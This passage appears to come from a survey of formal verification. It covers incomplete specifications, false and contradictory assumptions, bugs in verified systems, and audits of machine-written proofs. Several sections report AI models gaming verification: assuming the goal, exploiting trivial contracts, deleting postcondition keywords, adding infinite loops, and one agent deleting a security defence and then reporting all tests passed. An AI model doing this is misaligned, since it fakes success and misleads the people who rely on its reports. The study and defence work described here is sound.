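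A disagreement between two programs is more informative if both meet the same specification, because it proves that the specification allows more than one output. Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, searches for such pairs. It creates mutants of a verified program and keeps those that still verify against the unchanged contract. It then runs the original and the remaining mutants on up to about 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, looking for a difference in output.

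One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its contract requires only that the result be at least 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A mutant that always returns 0 also passes verification, which proves that the contract is incomplete. Anyone can confirm this by rerunning the two programs, whereas a completeness score depends on which wrong outputs a tester tries.

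DafnyCert adapts a check from VeriEquivBench to show that a specification allows only one output. The check calls the same method twice with the same input, and Dafny has to prove from the contract alone that the results are equal.

Of 3,910 verified Dafny methods, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications, meaning that they allow several outputs for some input. This share doesn't estimate how often models write weak specifications, because most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, for which a model was asked to write one strong and one weak specification per problem. Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Human labels were more reliable, but 19 of the 218 human-labelled specifications were also weak despite being labelled strong.

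A specification that allows several outputs can still be correct, so in SWE-Proof, Ma, Mikek and colleagues run the project's tests. Agents attack each specification by writing alternative programs. If a program verifies but fails the tests, the specification is too weak. If it verifies and passes, the specification may have allowed another correct solution. In one attack on the specification for a fix to Django, a web framework, two wrong programs verified because they used values that real code could obtain only with an extra database query.

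### Asking the user about a difference

When neither tests nor a standard can settle which output is right, someone has to ask the user. The question is easier to answer if it concerns a specific input. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* gives the example of a HumanEval task in which a program must check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs in the first. Some candidate specifications required the answer "true" when the second word is empty, and others required "false". The task description doesn't settle this, but the user can with one answer.

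The model wrote ten candidates in each of two formal languages. All ten in one language required "true", but eight of the ten in the other required "false". Agreement among candidates is therefore weak evidence that a requirement is clear, because someone using only the first language would have seen no disagreement.

Like TiCoder, some tools generate the distinguishing case automatically. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a case in which a program inserts a null value to choose between two formulas, though the user who answered was simulated. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) does the same for larger groups of candidates in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs.

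Questions about single inputs can be tedious to answer, so Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions in *Choose, Don't Label*. Their tool, Socrates, starts with programs that all fit the user's example. In one case, a user called Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. Her example photo also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling. Socrates describes a photo in which Alice and another person are smiling, and Alice chooses which faces should stay clear.

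Each answer corresponds to a Hoare triple that some of the candidates satisfy, and no candidate satisfies two of them. Socrates prefers questions that eliminate many candidates whatever the user answers:

guaranteed share eliminated = 1 − (largest group ÷ all candidates)

If a question splits twelve candidates into groups of ten, one and one, the answer may eliminate only two of them, whereas a split of four, four and four eliminates eight whatever the answer. Barnaby and colleagues report that users answered the method's questions 38% more accurately than questions that asked them to label examples. But the method can only choose among the candidates it has, so if all of them share an omission, no question will reveal it.

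A model can also ask questions before it writes a specification. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested this on the 189 Verina tasks, with a limit of three or ten questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and summarised the answers, and a model then wrote the specification in Lean. With GPT-5.6 as the writer, the share of correct specifications rose by as much as 6.3 points, to 65.6%. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote the specifications itself, the share fell at both limits, mainly because its postconditions were worse. Clearer requirements help only if the model can express them in Lean. A model with access to the reference solution answered the questions in place of a developer, so real users might be less helpful.

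### Is a specification easier to review than code?

All these methods leave a person to decide whether the specification is right. Whether that saves work is a matter of dispute.

De Moura argues that a specification is easier to write than an optimised program. Where it isn't, a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification. A model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always agree, which is the plan for lean-zip, a compression library. Kleppmann expects people to eventually stop reading generated code, just as they don't read compiled machine code. He accepts that getting the specification right will become the main challenge, but considers writing it far easier than writing a proof by hand. Most teams would otherwise review the code, not prove it correct by hand, so for them the relevant comparison is between writing a specification and reviewing code.

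In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits uses the term "specification inversion" for the problem that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Programmers normally work out what they want as they code, so writing the specification first means working it all out in advance and in full detail. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* adds that a specification is much harder to write if it has to connect to the code, because it can no longer leave out the program's details.

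The best reply to Livshits is that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* cites Rust's borrow checker, which guarantees that safe Rust code has no memory errors. That requirement is easy to understand and applies to programs of any size. Livshits also recommends verifying selected parts of a system. But the SSH code had a guarantee of this kind and still derived the wrong keys, so behaviour outside the guarantee needs a separate check.

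De Moura's strongest answer is the slow reference program. If that program is deterministic, it specifies the output for every input, so it can't omit a requirement about outputs. It can still be wrong, since a simple version of the SSH key derivation could contain the same transposed fields. The reviewer also has to read code again, though probably much less of it. De Moura adds that a failed proof exposes wrong assumptions. However, a missing requirement creates no proof obligation that could fail.

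Human reviewers may not notice that a requirement is missing. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people formal rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. Participants were right 45% of the time. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the specifications, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%. When the rules also allowed losing plans, as happens when a requirement is missing, participants were wrong more often than right.

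People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Replacing the symbols with English words made no significant difference, but the English was a literal translation, and a plain summary like the one Amster and colleagues generate might work better. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), a survey at the engineering company Bosch, 44% of participants found formal notation hard to understand and 34% found it easy.

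The two studies show that specifications are hard to review, but not that code is easier, because neither asked people to review the equivalent code. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) offers a practical test: verification is of doubtful value once the specification is longer or harder to read than the program.

Many teams could also share the work of review. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written standards and test vectors. With such a specification for SSH, the transposed fields would have caused a proof to fail. Most business software has no published standard, though, so its owners would still have to write and review their own specifications.

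## When the assumptions are false or contradictory

A proof that relies on a false assumption is still valid, but it covers only the runs in which the assumption is true. The damage depends on how many such runs there are.

| Problem with the assumption | Example | Runs the proof still covers |
|---|---|---|
| False on some inputs | Negating a number never overflows | All runs on other inputs |
| False of the deployed system | The network never delivers a message twice | Only runs in which the system happens to behave as assumed |
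| Contradicts another assumption | x is greater than 2, and x is less than 1 | None |

### One input out of four billion

*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) verifies a Dafny function that returns i if i is at least 0, and −i otherwise. The postcondition is that the result is at least 0. The proof is immediate because Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so −i is positive whenever i is negative.

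A Java function with the same logic uses 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Negating the smallest should give 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest. Java wraps the result back into range by subtracting 2³², which gives −2,147,483,648 again, so the function returns a negative number as an absolute value.

Vojdani ran both programs on 1,000 inputs, and they disagreed only on this one. A random sample of 1,000 from all 2³² possible inputs would include it about once in 4.3 million tries.

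The assumption that −i always fits in 32 bits is false for one input, −2,147,483,648. For the other 4,294,967,295 inputs, the Java function has the property proved in Dafny. But a program that uses abs(h) % 10 to choose one of ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, would compute slot −8 when h is that value.

Vojdani gives two ways to repair the contract:

| Repair | Precondition | Postcondition | Consequence for the caller |
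|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the promise | None | Result is at least 0 or equals −2,147,483,648 | Must handle a negative result |
| Restrict the inputs | i is not −2,147,483,648 | Result is at least 0 | Must show that it never passes that value |

The first repair is weaker than necessary because it allows the negative result for every input, including 5. A tighter postcondition would allow that result only when i is −2,147,483,648.

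Java's standard `Math.abs` returns a negative result for the smallest `int`, as documented. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* describes a function, added in Java 15, that throws an exception for that input instead. `absExact` checks the assumption at run time, so the caller doesn't have to prove it in advance.

When building Cedar, its access-policy language, Amazon also compared a verified model with ordinary code. The proofs are about a model written in Dafny, and later in Lean, while the production code is in Rust. According to figures Vojdani cites, writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks policies, and random testing exposed another 21. Some of those tests covered parts outside the model, so not all 21 were disagreements between the model and the code.

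### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In a deployed system, the false assumption often concerns code or equipment outside the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs:

- IronFleet, the Dafny system mentioned earlier, uses the MultiPaxos protocol to keep replicated servers in agreement.
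- Verdi does the same with the Raft protocol. Its proofs are in Rocq.
- Chapar, also verified in Rocq, is a replicated data store that promises causal consistency, meaning that a client who can see an effect can also see its cause.

The researchers found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
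|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeats the condition of the branch it is in, so it can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Shim layer: communication | 5 | A server applies a duplicated message twice |
| Shim layer: disk | 3 | A server deletes its old snapshot before the new one is safely on disk |
| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 | A message is too large for the buffer |
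| Protocols | 0 | |

The duplicated message shows how a valid proof can fail to protect users. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may lose packets or deliver them twice. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this sequence:

1. One client stores "NA" under `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under `key-effect`.
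3. The network delivers the first update again, which resets `key` to "NA".
4. A third client reads "Reply" under `key-effect` but "NA" under `key`, so it sees the effect without the cause.

Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network has the properties stated in their formal model. That is correct, but the proof established only this conditional guarantee. UDP lacks those properties, so users of a server that relies on it still don't get causal consistency.

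One resource bug arose in code generated from a verified recursive function. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server called the function to list the missing entries and ran out of stack memory. The proof assumed unlimited memory, but this assumption wasn't written in any contract.

The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, though they looked for them specifically during more than eight months of work. This is evidence in favour of verification. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users to report bugs.

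Fonseca and colleagues concluded that teams should test the assumptions directly. Their toolkit runs the shim layer without the verified code and simulates failures that the operating system permits, such as duplicated and reordered packets, interrupted disk writes and unexpected errors. Together with checks on the specifications and tools, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers built the toolkit after finding those bugs, so this rate doesn't predict how many new ones it would find.

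### Contracts on unverified libraries

AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* explains that the SPARK verifier GNATprove normally assumes a function's contract when it analyses the callers, and verifies the contract when it analyses the function's own code. If the function belongs to a C library, GNATprove can't verify the contract, but it can still prove the callers by assuming that the contract holds.

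Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, in *Explicit Assumptions*, describe how one industrial project handled this. Its user-interface program had 61,000 lines of SPARK that called into 26,000 lines of C. The team listed ten assumptions that the SPARK proofs made about the C code and chose a way to check each one. These are four of them:

| Assumption about the C code | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
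| Parameter types match those in SPARK | A tool generated both from one description |
| Functions have no side effects | Automatic analysis against a C coding standard |
| Functions respect their contracts | Manual review and tests |
| No run-time errors occur | Tests |

The last two rest on tests and review, so a SPARK proof that uses them is no stronger than that evidence. Kanig and colleagues report that the approach worked reliably but took a lot of time and paperwork. They propose that verifiers print each result as an implication, "if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then C", where C is the claim and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions behind it. A team that finds a false assumption could then look up every claim that depends on it.

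Run-time checks can monitor these assumptions in the deployed program. A wrapper around the library function checks the precondition before each call and the postcondition afterwards. For an unverified sorting library, the wrapper would check that the output is an ascending permutation of the input. If either check fails, the program can stop before the verified code uses a wrong result.

Several tools support testing the assumptions behind a proof. Contracts in current versions of SPARK are executable, so the same contract can serve in a proof and in a test. Dafny's `--test-assumptions` option tests the contracts of external code. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes a toolkit that generates tests to check whether verified postconditions still hold after Dafny has compiled the program to another language, such as C#.

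A run-time check examines only the calls that occur, and it detects a violation without preventing it. Some assumptions, such as that each packet arrives only once, can't be checked from a single call. To detect a duplicate, a server has to keep a record of the packets it has already received. It can then use that record to discard duplicates, which makes the assumption true instead of monitoring it.

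### A contract that any code satisfies

Certora, whose verifier checks blockchain programs, gives an example with the preconditions x > 2 and x < 1 and the postcondition f(x) = 2. No number satisfies both preconditions, so the proof is vacuous and succeeds whatever f does.

A contradictory precondition usually comes to light inside a larger verified program, because callers can't prove it unless the call can never happen. No verified caller has to prove the outermost function's precondition, so a contradiction there can go unnoticed.

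Contradictions in library contracts are more dangerous, because they affect the callers' proofs. Suppose the contract of an unimplemented function `find(a, x)` promises a position i in the list a with a[i] = x, and has no precondition. If a program searches [1, 2] for 5, the verifier will assume that one of those two elements equals 5, and can then prove anything about the rest of the program. The contract needs a precondition that x occurs in a, or a postcondition that covers the case where it doesn't.

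### Finding the contradiction

Take a function that transfers money, with four assumptions:

1. The amount is at least 100.
2. The amount is no greater than the balance.
3. The balance is at most 50.
4. The fee is at least 0.

The first check is to ask a solver for a state in which all four are true. None exists here, because the balance would have to be at least 100 and at most 50. When a state does exist, someone should check that it can occur in practice. Finding one state also doesn't rule out contradictions in others. The contract for `find` is consistent for every list that contains x, just as the airline policy discussed earlier contradicted itself only for certain passengers.

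The second check looks for contradictions that arise partway through a program, such as after a library call. An engineer inserts the assertion "false" at that point and runs the verifier. If the proof succeeds, either the premises there contradict each other or the program can never reach that point. Unreachable code can be harmless, as in a branch that handles an error the code has already excluded. If the proof fails, the premises may still be contradictory in a way the prover couldn't find. Showing that they are consistent requires a state that satisfies all of them.

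A verifier can also detect contradictory premises from an ordinary proof. When the premises and the negated goal can't all be true, many solvers return an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of these formulas that already conflicts. If the core doesn't include the negated goal, the premises contradict each other. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) uses such cores to find contradictory assumptions. Dafny's *Proof Dependencies* (2023) describes a flag, `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, that reports any proof completed without using the goal. Its example is a method that calls an unimplemented `Find` function whose specification is wrong.

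The premises can be contradictory even when this warning does not appear. If the solver happens to find a conflict that involves the goal, the core will include the goal and the contradiction will go undetected.

The core may also contain formulas that aren't needed for the conflict. To reduce it, a tool removes one formula at a time and reruns the solver. The first three assumptions still conflict without assumption 4, so the tool leaves it out. Removing any one of those three makes the remaining formulas satisfiable, so the tool keeps them all. The result is a minimal conflicting subset, meaning that every formula in it is necessary for the conflict. Checking the assumptions two at a time would have missed this conflict because each pair is consistent.

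The subset doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Perhaps the minimum transfer should be 10, or perhaps the balance limit comes from a test account and doesn't belong in the contract. Whoever fixes one conflict should run the check again, since there may be another.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

A model checker's result can be vacuous even when its premises are consistent. For example, the requirement "whenever a process requests the lock, it eventually gets it" is true of every run of a model in which no process ever requests the lock, so the check tests nothing about how the lock works.

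Ilan Beer and colleagues, and later Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, developed a test for such cases. It replaces part of the formula with a constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the model again. If the formula still holds, that part had no effect on the result.

Suppose a specification requires that whenever a process asks for the lock, it eventually gets it. The test can replace "it eventually gets it" with "false", so the formula means that no process ever asks. If the model satisfies this version too, the original result was vacuous. The test can instead replace "a process asks for the lock" with "true", so the formula means that the process keeps getting the lock whether or not it asks. A system that hands out the lock in turn might satisfy this version by design, so a vacuous result deserves investigation but is not always a mistake.

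### Requirements that contradict each other

Contradictory assumptions make every program pass. If the requirements contradict each other instead, no output can satisfy them all. Only code that never finishes meets such a contract, because a Hoare triple covers only runs that finish.

A person or model facing an impossible requirement may change it instead of reporting it. Vojdani describes a user who asked for a function in which each value is the sum of three earlier ones, but mistyped n − 3 as n − 4. Computing the value for 3 then required a value for −1, which doesn't exist, so the specification failed verification. The model added a special case for 3. Everything then verified, but the function gave 3 instead of 4 for n = 5. Back-translation into English exposed the change.

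In coding tasks, the contradiction is often between the description and the tests. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, mention an agent that faced a corrupted test, deleted the security defence the task had told it to preserve, and reported that all tests passed. Their system, published in October 2026, tries to prove that such a task is impossible before an agent starts work:

1. A model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program for the intended behaviour.
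2. The same model, in a separate role, translates the tests into Lean.
3. In a third role, it writes a connector that feeds each test's inputs to the program from step 1 and compares the result with what the test demands.
4. Lean checks a proof that at least one comparison fails.

One task requires Django to print years with four digits, so year 1 should be "0001". The corrupted test checks for "001" instead. The Lean program pads every year to four digits, and the proof just computes "0001" and checks that it differs from "001", so no program that agrees with the Lean version can pass that test.

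Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench. Each detected conflict is supported by a Lean proof or, if there is none, by a disagreement observed when running the Lean program. The last row shows a simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol judges each task five times and the majority decides.

| Method | Conflicts detected | Detected with proof | Conflicts missed | Inconclusive | False alarms on original tasks |
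|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Majority of five judgements, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

The researchers emphasise that SpecGuard misses far fewer conflicts than the judge. But when both use the same model, SpecGuard detects slightly fewer conflicts and raises more false alarms. It misses fewer because it returns "inconclusive" for a third of the tasks, whereas the judge always gives a verdict. Treating inconclusive tasks as suspect would catch about 92% of the conflicts but hold back roughly 24% of the sound tasks.

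Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol proved eight and found one more by running the Lean program. It missed one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

The proofs concern the Lean versions of the description and the tests, and Lean can't check whether those versions match the originals. An expert examined 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 60 came from tasks that really were in conflict, so this sample provides little evidence of how often a sound task receives a false proof.

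One of the spurious proofs was vacuous. The corrupted test required an error where the description called for none, but the Lean program had no way to represent an error. The connector returned "fails" without checking the test, so the same proof would have succeeded whatever the test required. The proof therefore provided no evidence for the verdict, although the verdict was correct.

The Lean program also produces exactly one output for each input, so if the description allows several, a test that requires a different valid output will look like a conflict. For 51 tasks, the corrupted test concerned behaviour that the description doesn't determine, so the right answer was "inconclusive". GPT-5.6 Sol still produced a proof of conflict in 32% of its runs on these tasks, perhaps partly because the Lean program allows only one output.

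### Contradictions and empty requirements in temporal logic

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, apply a simpler check to requirements about behaviour over time. Their system translates a sentence into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program called Spot then checks the formula in two ways:

- **Satisfiability:** at least one run must satisfy the formula. "The valve is always open and eventually closed" fails this check.
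- **Validity:** at least one run must violate the formula. "The valve eventually opens or stays closed forever" fails this check, because it is true of every run and so requires nothing.

Quansah and Bonnah also rewarded the model during training for formulas that pass. This raised the share of translations equivalent to the reference formula from 18.2% to 27.8%.

The two checks, together with the rejection of formulas that don't parse, caught 28.4% of the wrong translations. The other 71.6% were satisfiable and not always true, but had the wrong meaning. Most often, the model put an operator in the wrong place, for example by writing "if p holds until q, then r" instead of "p holds until q implies r". Only about a third of the formulas that pass both checks are equivalent to the reference. The published figures for how many pass differ slightly, but the share is about a third with either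 figure.

Spot also checks each formula separately, so "the valve is always open" and "the valve eventually closes" both pass, though no system can satisfy both. A team with a list of requirements also has to join them into a single formula and check that.

### A bound on the chance of a false conclusion

Few premises are certain, and a proof may depend on many of them. If premises γ₁ to γₙ entail a conclusion φ, the probability of φ has a simple lower bound:

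P(φ) ≥ 1 − [P(γ₁ is false) + … + P(γₙ is false)]

The derivation takes three steps:

1. By entailment, φ is true whenever all the premises are true. So if φ is false, at least one premise is false, and P(φ is false) is at most P(at least one premise is false).
2. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. This is Boole's inequality.
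3. P(φ is false) is therefore at most that sum, and subtracting from 1 gives the bound.

With twenty premises that each have a 1% chance of being false, φ has a probability of at least 1 − 20 × 0.01, or 80%. This bound holds whether or not the premises are independent. If they are independent, all twenty are true with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If they are always false together, the probability that all twenty are true is 99%.

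The conclusion may be more probable than the bound, because it can be true even if a premise is false. But the bound falls quickly as premises are added, and with a hundred premises that each have a 1% chance of error, it is zero. Removing premises the proof doesn't need therefore raises the bound. Dafny also has a flag for finding these, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`.

Contradictory premises also make the bound uninformative. At least one of them is always false, so their probabilities of error must add up to at least 1. Assigning a 1% chance of error to each of twenty contradictory premises is therefore a mistake, but the formula can't detect it, so the check for contradictions has to come before the formula is applied.

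The bound also covers only the premises on the list. For Verdi, a careful list might have included the network and the disk but not the size of the stack. Because φ is a formal statement, the bound applies to what the user wanted only if the list includes the premise that the specification is faithful. If that premise has a 10% chance of being false, it lowers the bound in the example from 80% to 70%, as much as ten of the other premises would.

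The formula also doesn't supply the probabilities. Some can be measured, such as how often a network duplicates packets. Others express a person's uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether a specification is faithful. If it isn't, running the program repeatedly won't average out the error.

Measured rates also hold only if nobody is choosing the inputs. Among random 32-bit integers, −2,147,483,648 comes up about once in four billion, but an attacker who knows it breaks the program can send it with every request.

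## Proofs that rest on assumptions nobody has proved

Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network in their formal model, where anyone could read the assumption. A person or a language model stuck on a proof can also add an assumption inside the proof itself, and the verifier may then report the same success as for a complete proof.

### Why verifiers accept unproved facts

Verification languages let programmers assume facts without proof because no proof covers everything a program depends on. According to Strelbytska and colleagues, the legitimate uses are assumptions about hardware, libraries and the environment. In Verus, a programmer can mark the contract of an operating-system call as trusted, much as SPARK projects do with C libraries. Languages also allow assumptions in unfinished proofs. Lean provides a placeholder for a missing proof, so someone proving a long theorem can check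 that the overall argument works before proving each lemma.

Unproved facts take four main forms:

- An assumption adds a fact to the premises at one point in a proof.
- A trusted contract lets callers rely on a function's postcondition, though nobody has checked the function's body.
- An axiom is a statement that any proof in the project may use.
- A placeholder closes the current goal without a proof.

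Suppose a model has written a sorting function, and one proof obligation is still open. Let G be the statement "the output is in ascending order", and let Γ be the set of premises the proof is allowed to use.

| Situation | Premises | Goal | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open obligation | Γ | G | Not proved |
| The model assumes G | Γ and G | G | Proved |

The second result is correct, but it establishes only that the output is in ascending order if we assume that it is. A function that returns its input unchanged would also pass. The verifier's summary still shows no errors, so a reader who sees only the summary can't tell this result from a real proof.

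### When the reward depends only on acceptance

A model that earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts its work has no reason to prefer the real proof. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) expresses this as a sum. If p is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, then

p = p(correct) + p(wrong but accepted).

The average reward is p, so it doesn't depend on how p divides between the two terms. With invented numbers for 100 attempts:

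| Stage | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Average reward | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 10 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Later | 20 | 40 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Later still | 15 | 55 | 0.70 | 79% |

Someone watching only the reward would see no change and then an improvement. But between the start and the last stage, the number of correct answers falls while the reward rises, which the paper counts as reward hacking.

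Training tends to push a model toward unproved assumptions if wrong answers are easier to get accepted than right ones. Proving a postcondition may take a hundred lines, while assuming it takes one. A model that writes its own specifications can take a similar shortcut, because a specification that requires nothing of the code will verify, while a meaningful one may not. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward when the model adds an assumption, changes the code, or writes a trivial specification, such as a postcondition that is always true.

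The problem can also build up without reinforcement learning. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, which produced 6.9 million verified Rust programs for training. A model writes programs with proofs, Verus checks them, and the accepted ones help train the next model. If an accepted proof assumes its conclusion, the next model learns to imitate it. The researchers found that smaller models were particularly prone to writing such proofs, and warn that the proofs would become more and more common without a filter. A model may also assume what it should prove with no further training, as one of Philipp's SPARK agents did when it silenced obligations it couldn't prove.

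### Full reward from weak contracts

A model can also earn the full reward without adding an assumption or changing the contract. In a May 2026 thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write verified Dafny programs. The tasks came from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, with 618 for training and 265 held out. Each had a description, a contract and an empty method to fill in.

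The reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each training task and compared each attempt's score with the average of the eight. An attempt scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that changed the contract or disabled verification also scored 0.

On the held-out tasks, the average score rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 and then fell to 0.539, while the score on training tasks reached 0.752. The thesis's abstract gives the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures are average scores that include partial credit for code that only compiles, not pass rates. An average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, and the starting average of 0.022 could mean that none did.

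Tan then read the outputs that the system had logged throughout training for five held-out tasks. The programs that verified were often very short, and the model soon produced nearly the same text at every checkpoint. This was measured by similarity to the final output, so only how early the similarity rose is informative, because it has to reach its maximum by the end.

Two of the tasks show how short programs earned full reward:

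- **A trivial specification.** A task called Cowbell Packing had a contract that required only a result of at least 0. The model's program returned 0 every time.
- **A leaked solution.** Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. The contract defined a helper function that computes a·b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program called the helper.

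Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because each meets its contract. The packing program returns 0, which doesn't solve the user's problem, but the farm program returns the right area as long as the helper is right. The farm task still failed as training, because the model could pass without working out the formula.

Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the contract or used a forbidden construct. The program that returns 0 did neither, so it counts as a strict success. A model that has learned mainly to look for weak contracts can therefore have a hack rate of zero.

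Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak contracts. To remove tasks with weak contracts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in the benchmark for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. The filter kept only 29% of the tasks from APPS, the source of the original training set, and 58% of the rest. This suggests that the first experiment used an unusually poor set, though the filter also removed tasks that were too easy.

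On the filtered tasks, the same small model peaked at an average score of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A larger model, given up to four attempts per task and Dafny's error messages after each failure, went from verifying 5.4% of held-out tasks to 31.1%. The abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7%, but that is the small model's final average score.

### Auditing a proof

An audit checks that the generator has proved the original claim from approved premises. It has four steps:

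1. **Restore every declaration the generator was not allowed to change.** The auditor copies the generator's work from the permitted regions into a fresh copy of the task and runs the verifier on that. Any weakened specification or deleted obligation elsewhere in the file returns to its original form.
2. **Compare the specifications before and after.** This matters most when the generator returns a whole file. The comparison has to include the definitions that the specifications use, because changing what "sorted" means weakens a contract without changing its text.
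3. **List the axioms the proof depends on, and allow only approved ones.** Lean can print this list for any theorem, including axioms that enter through a lemma.
4. **Reject unproved facts inside proofs.** If the verifier can't list everything a proof depends on, the auditor searches the text for assumptions, trusted contracts and placeholders that were not in the original task. Those already in the task may be legitimate statements about a library.

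VeruSyn carries out the comparison in step 2 with hashes, short codes computed from a text. It parses both versions of the program, computes a hash for each function's specification, and rejects the output if a function is missing or a hash has changed. In one rejected output, the model had deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, so Verus parsed them as preconditions and the function assumed everything it was supposed to guarantee. A hash comparison also rejects harmless changes, such as rewriting "P and Q" as "Q and P", but the only harm is that some good proofs are lost.

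One kind of failure passed all of these comparisons. Some models added an infinite loop just before the function returned. Verus accepted the postcondition, which, like a Hoare triple, covered only runs that finish. Verus now prevents this by requiring a proof that every loop terminates.

Strelbytska and colleagues use a structural comparison for step 2 and a search for new trust markers for step 4. A model with broad permissions could bypass the audit, so they also run the model that writes the proofs under its own user account and prevent it from editing the checks, altering the record of their results, or merging its own work.

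An assumption can also enter earlier, when someone translates the specification. Strelbytska and colleagues required the assumptions in each translated specification in their evaluation tasks to match those in the TLA+ original. They say that when a property needs an extra assumption, it remains difficult to decide whether that assumption is fair.

### Vero: verifying whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) applies such audits to much larger tasks. The benchmark has 43 Lean projects translated from real repositories, 30 from Python and the others from Dafny, Verus and Coq. The projects include a cryptography library, a smart contract and a key-value store, and together they contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove.

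In "code and proof" mode, the agent writes the functions and proves that they meet the specifications. In "proof only" mode, it proves the same specifications for functions that the researchers supply. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification within 90 minutes.

| Agent | Solved, code and proof | Solved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
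| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications in code-and-proof mode but solved only 63% of the repositories. No agent solved the ten hardest repositories in either mode. In one of these, a smart contract called PiggyBank, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. Those they proved, such as "only the owner can smash the piggy bank", concern a single call. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, so their proofs need an invariant that holds throughout a history of calls.

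The time limit probably held back the weaker agents. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had written no proof for about 78% of the specifications they failed. In successful runs, most of the proof text was lemmas shared by several specifications, so an agent had to build a small library of lemmas before most of the proofs could succeed.

### What Vero's audits rejected

Vero's grader has three layers. The first restores everything outside the permitted regions, as in step 1. This layer has no rejection count because it undoes forbidden edits before grading begins.

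The second layer is an axiom allowlist, which accepts the three standard axioms of Lean's logic and any others the researchers have approved for a particular repository. It rejected 368 results. If that figure covers all eight combinations of agent and mode, it is about 1.7% of the 21,640 results.

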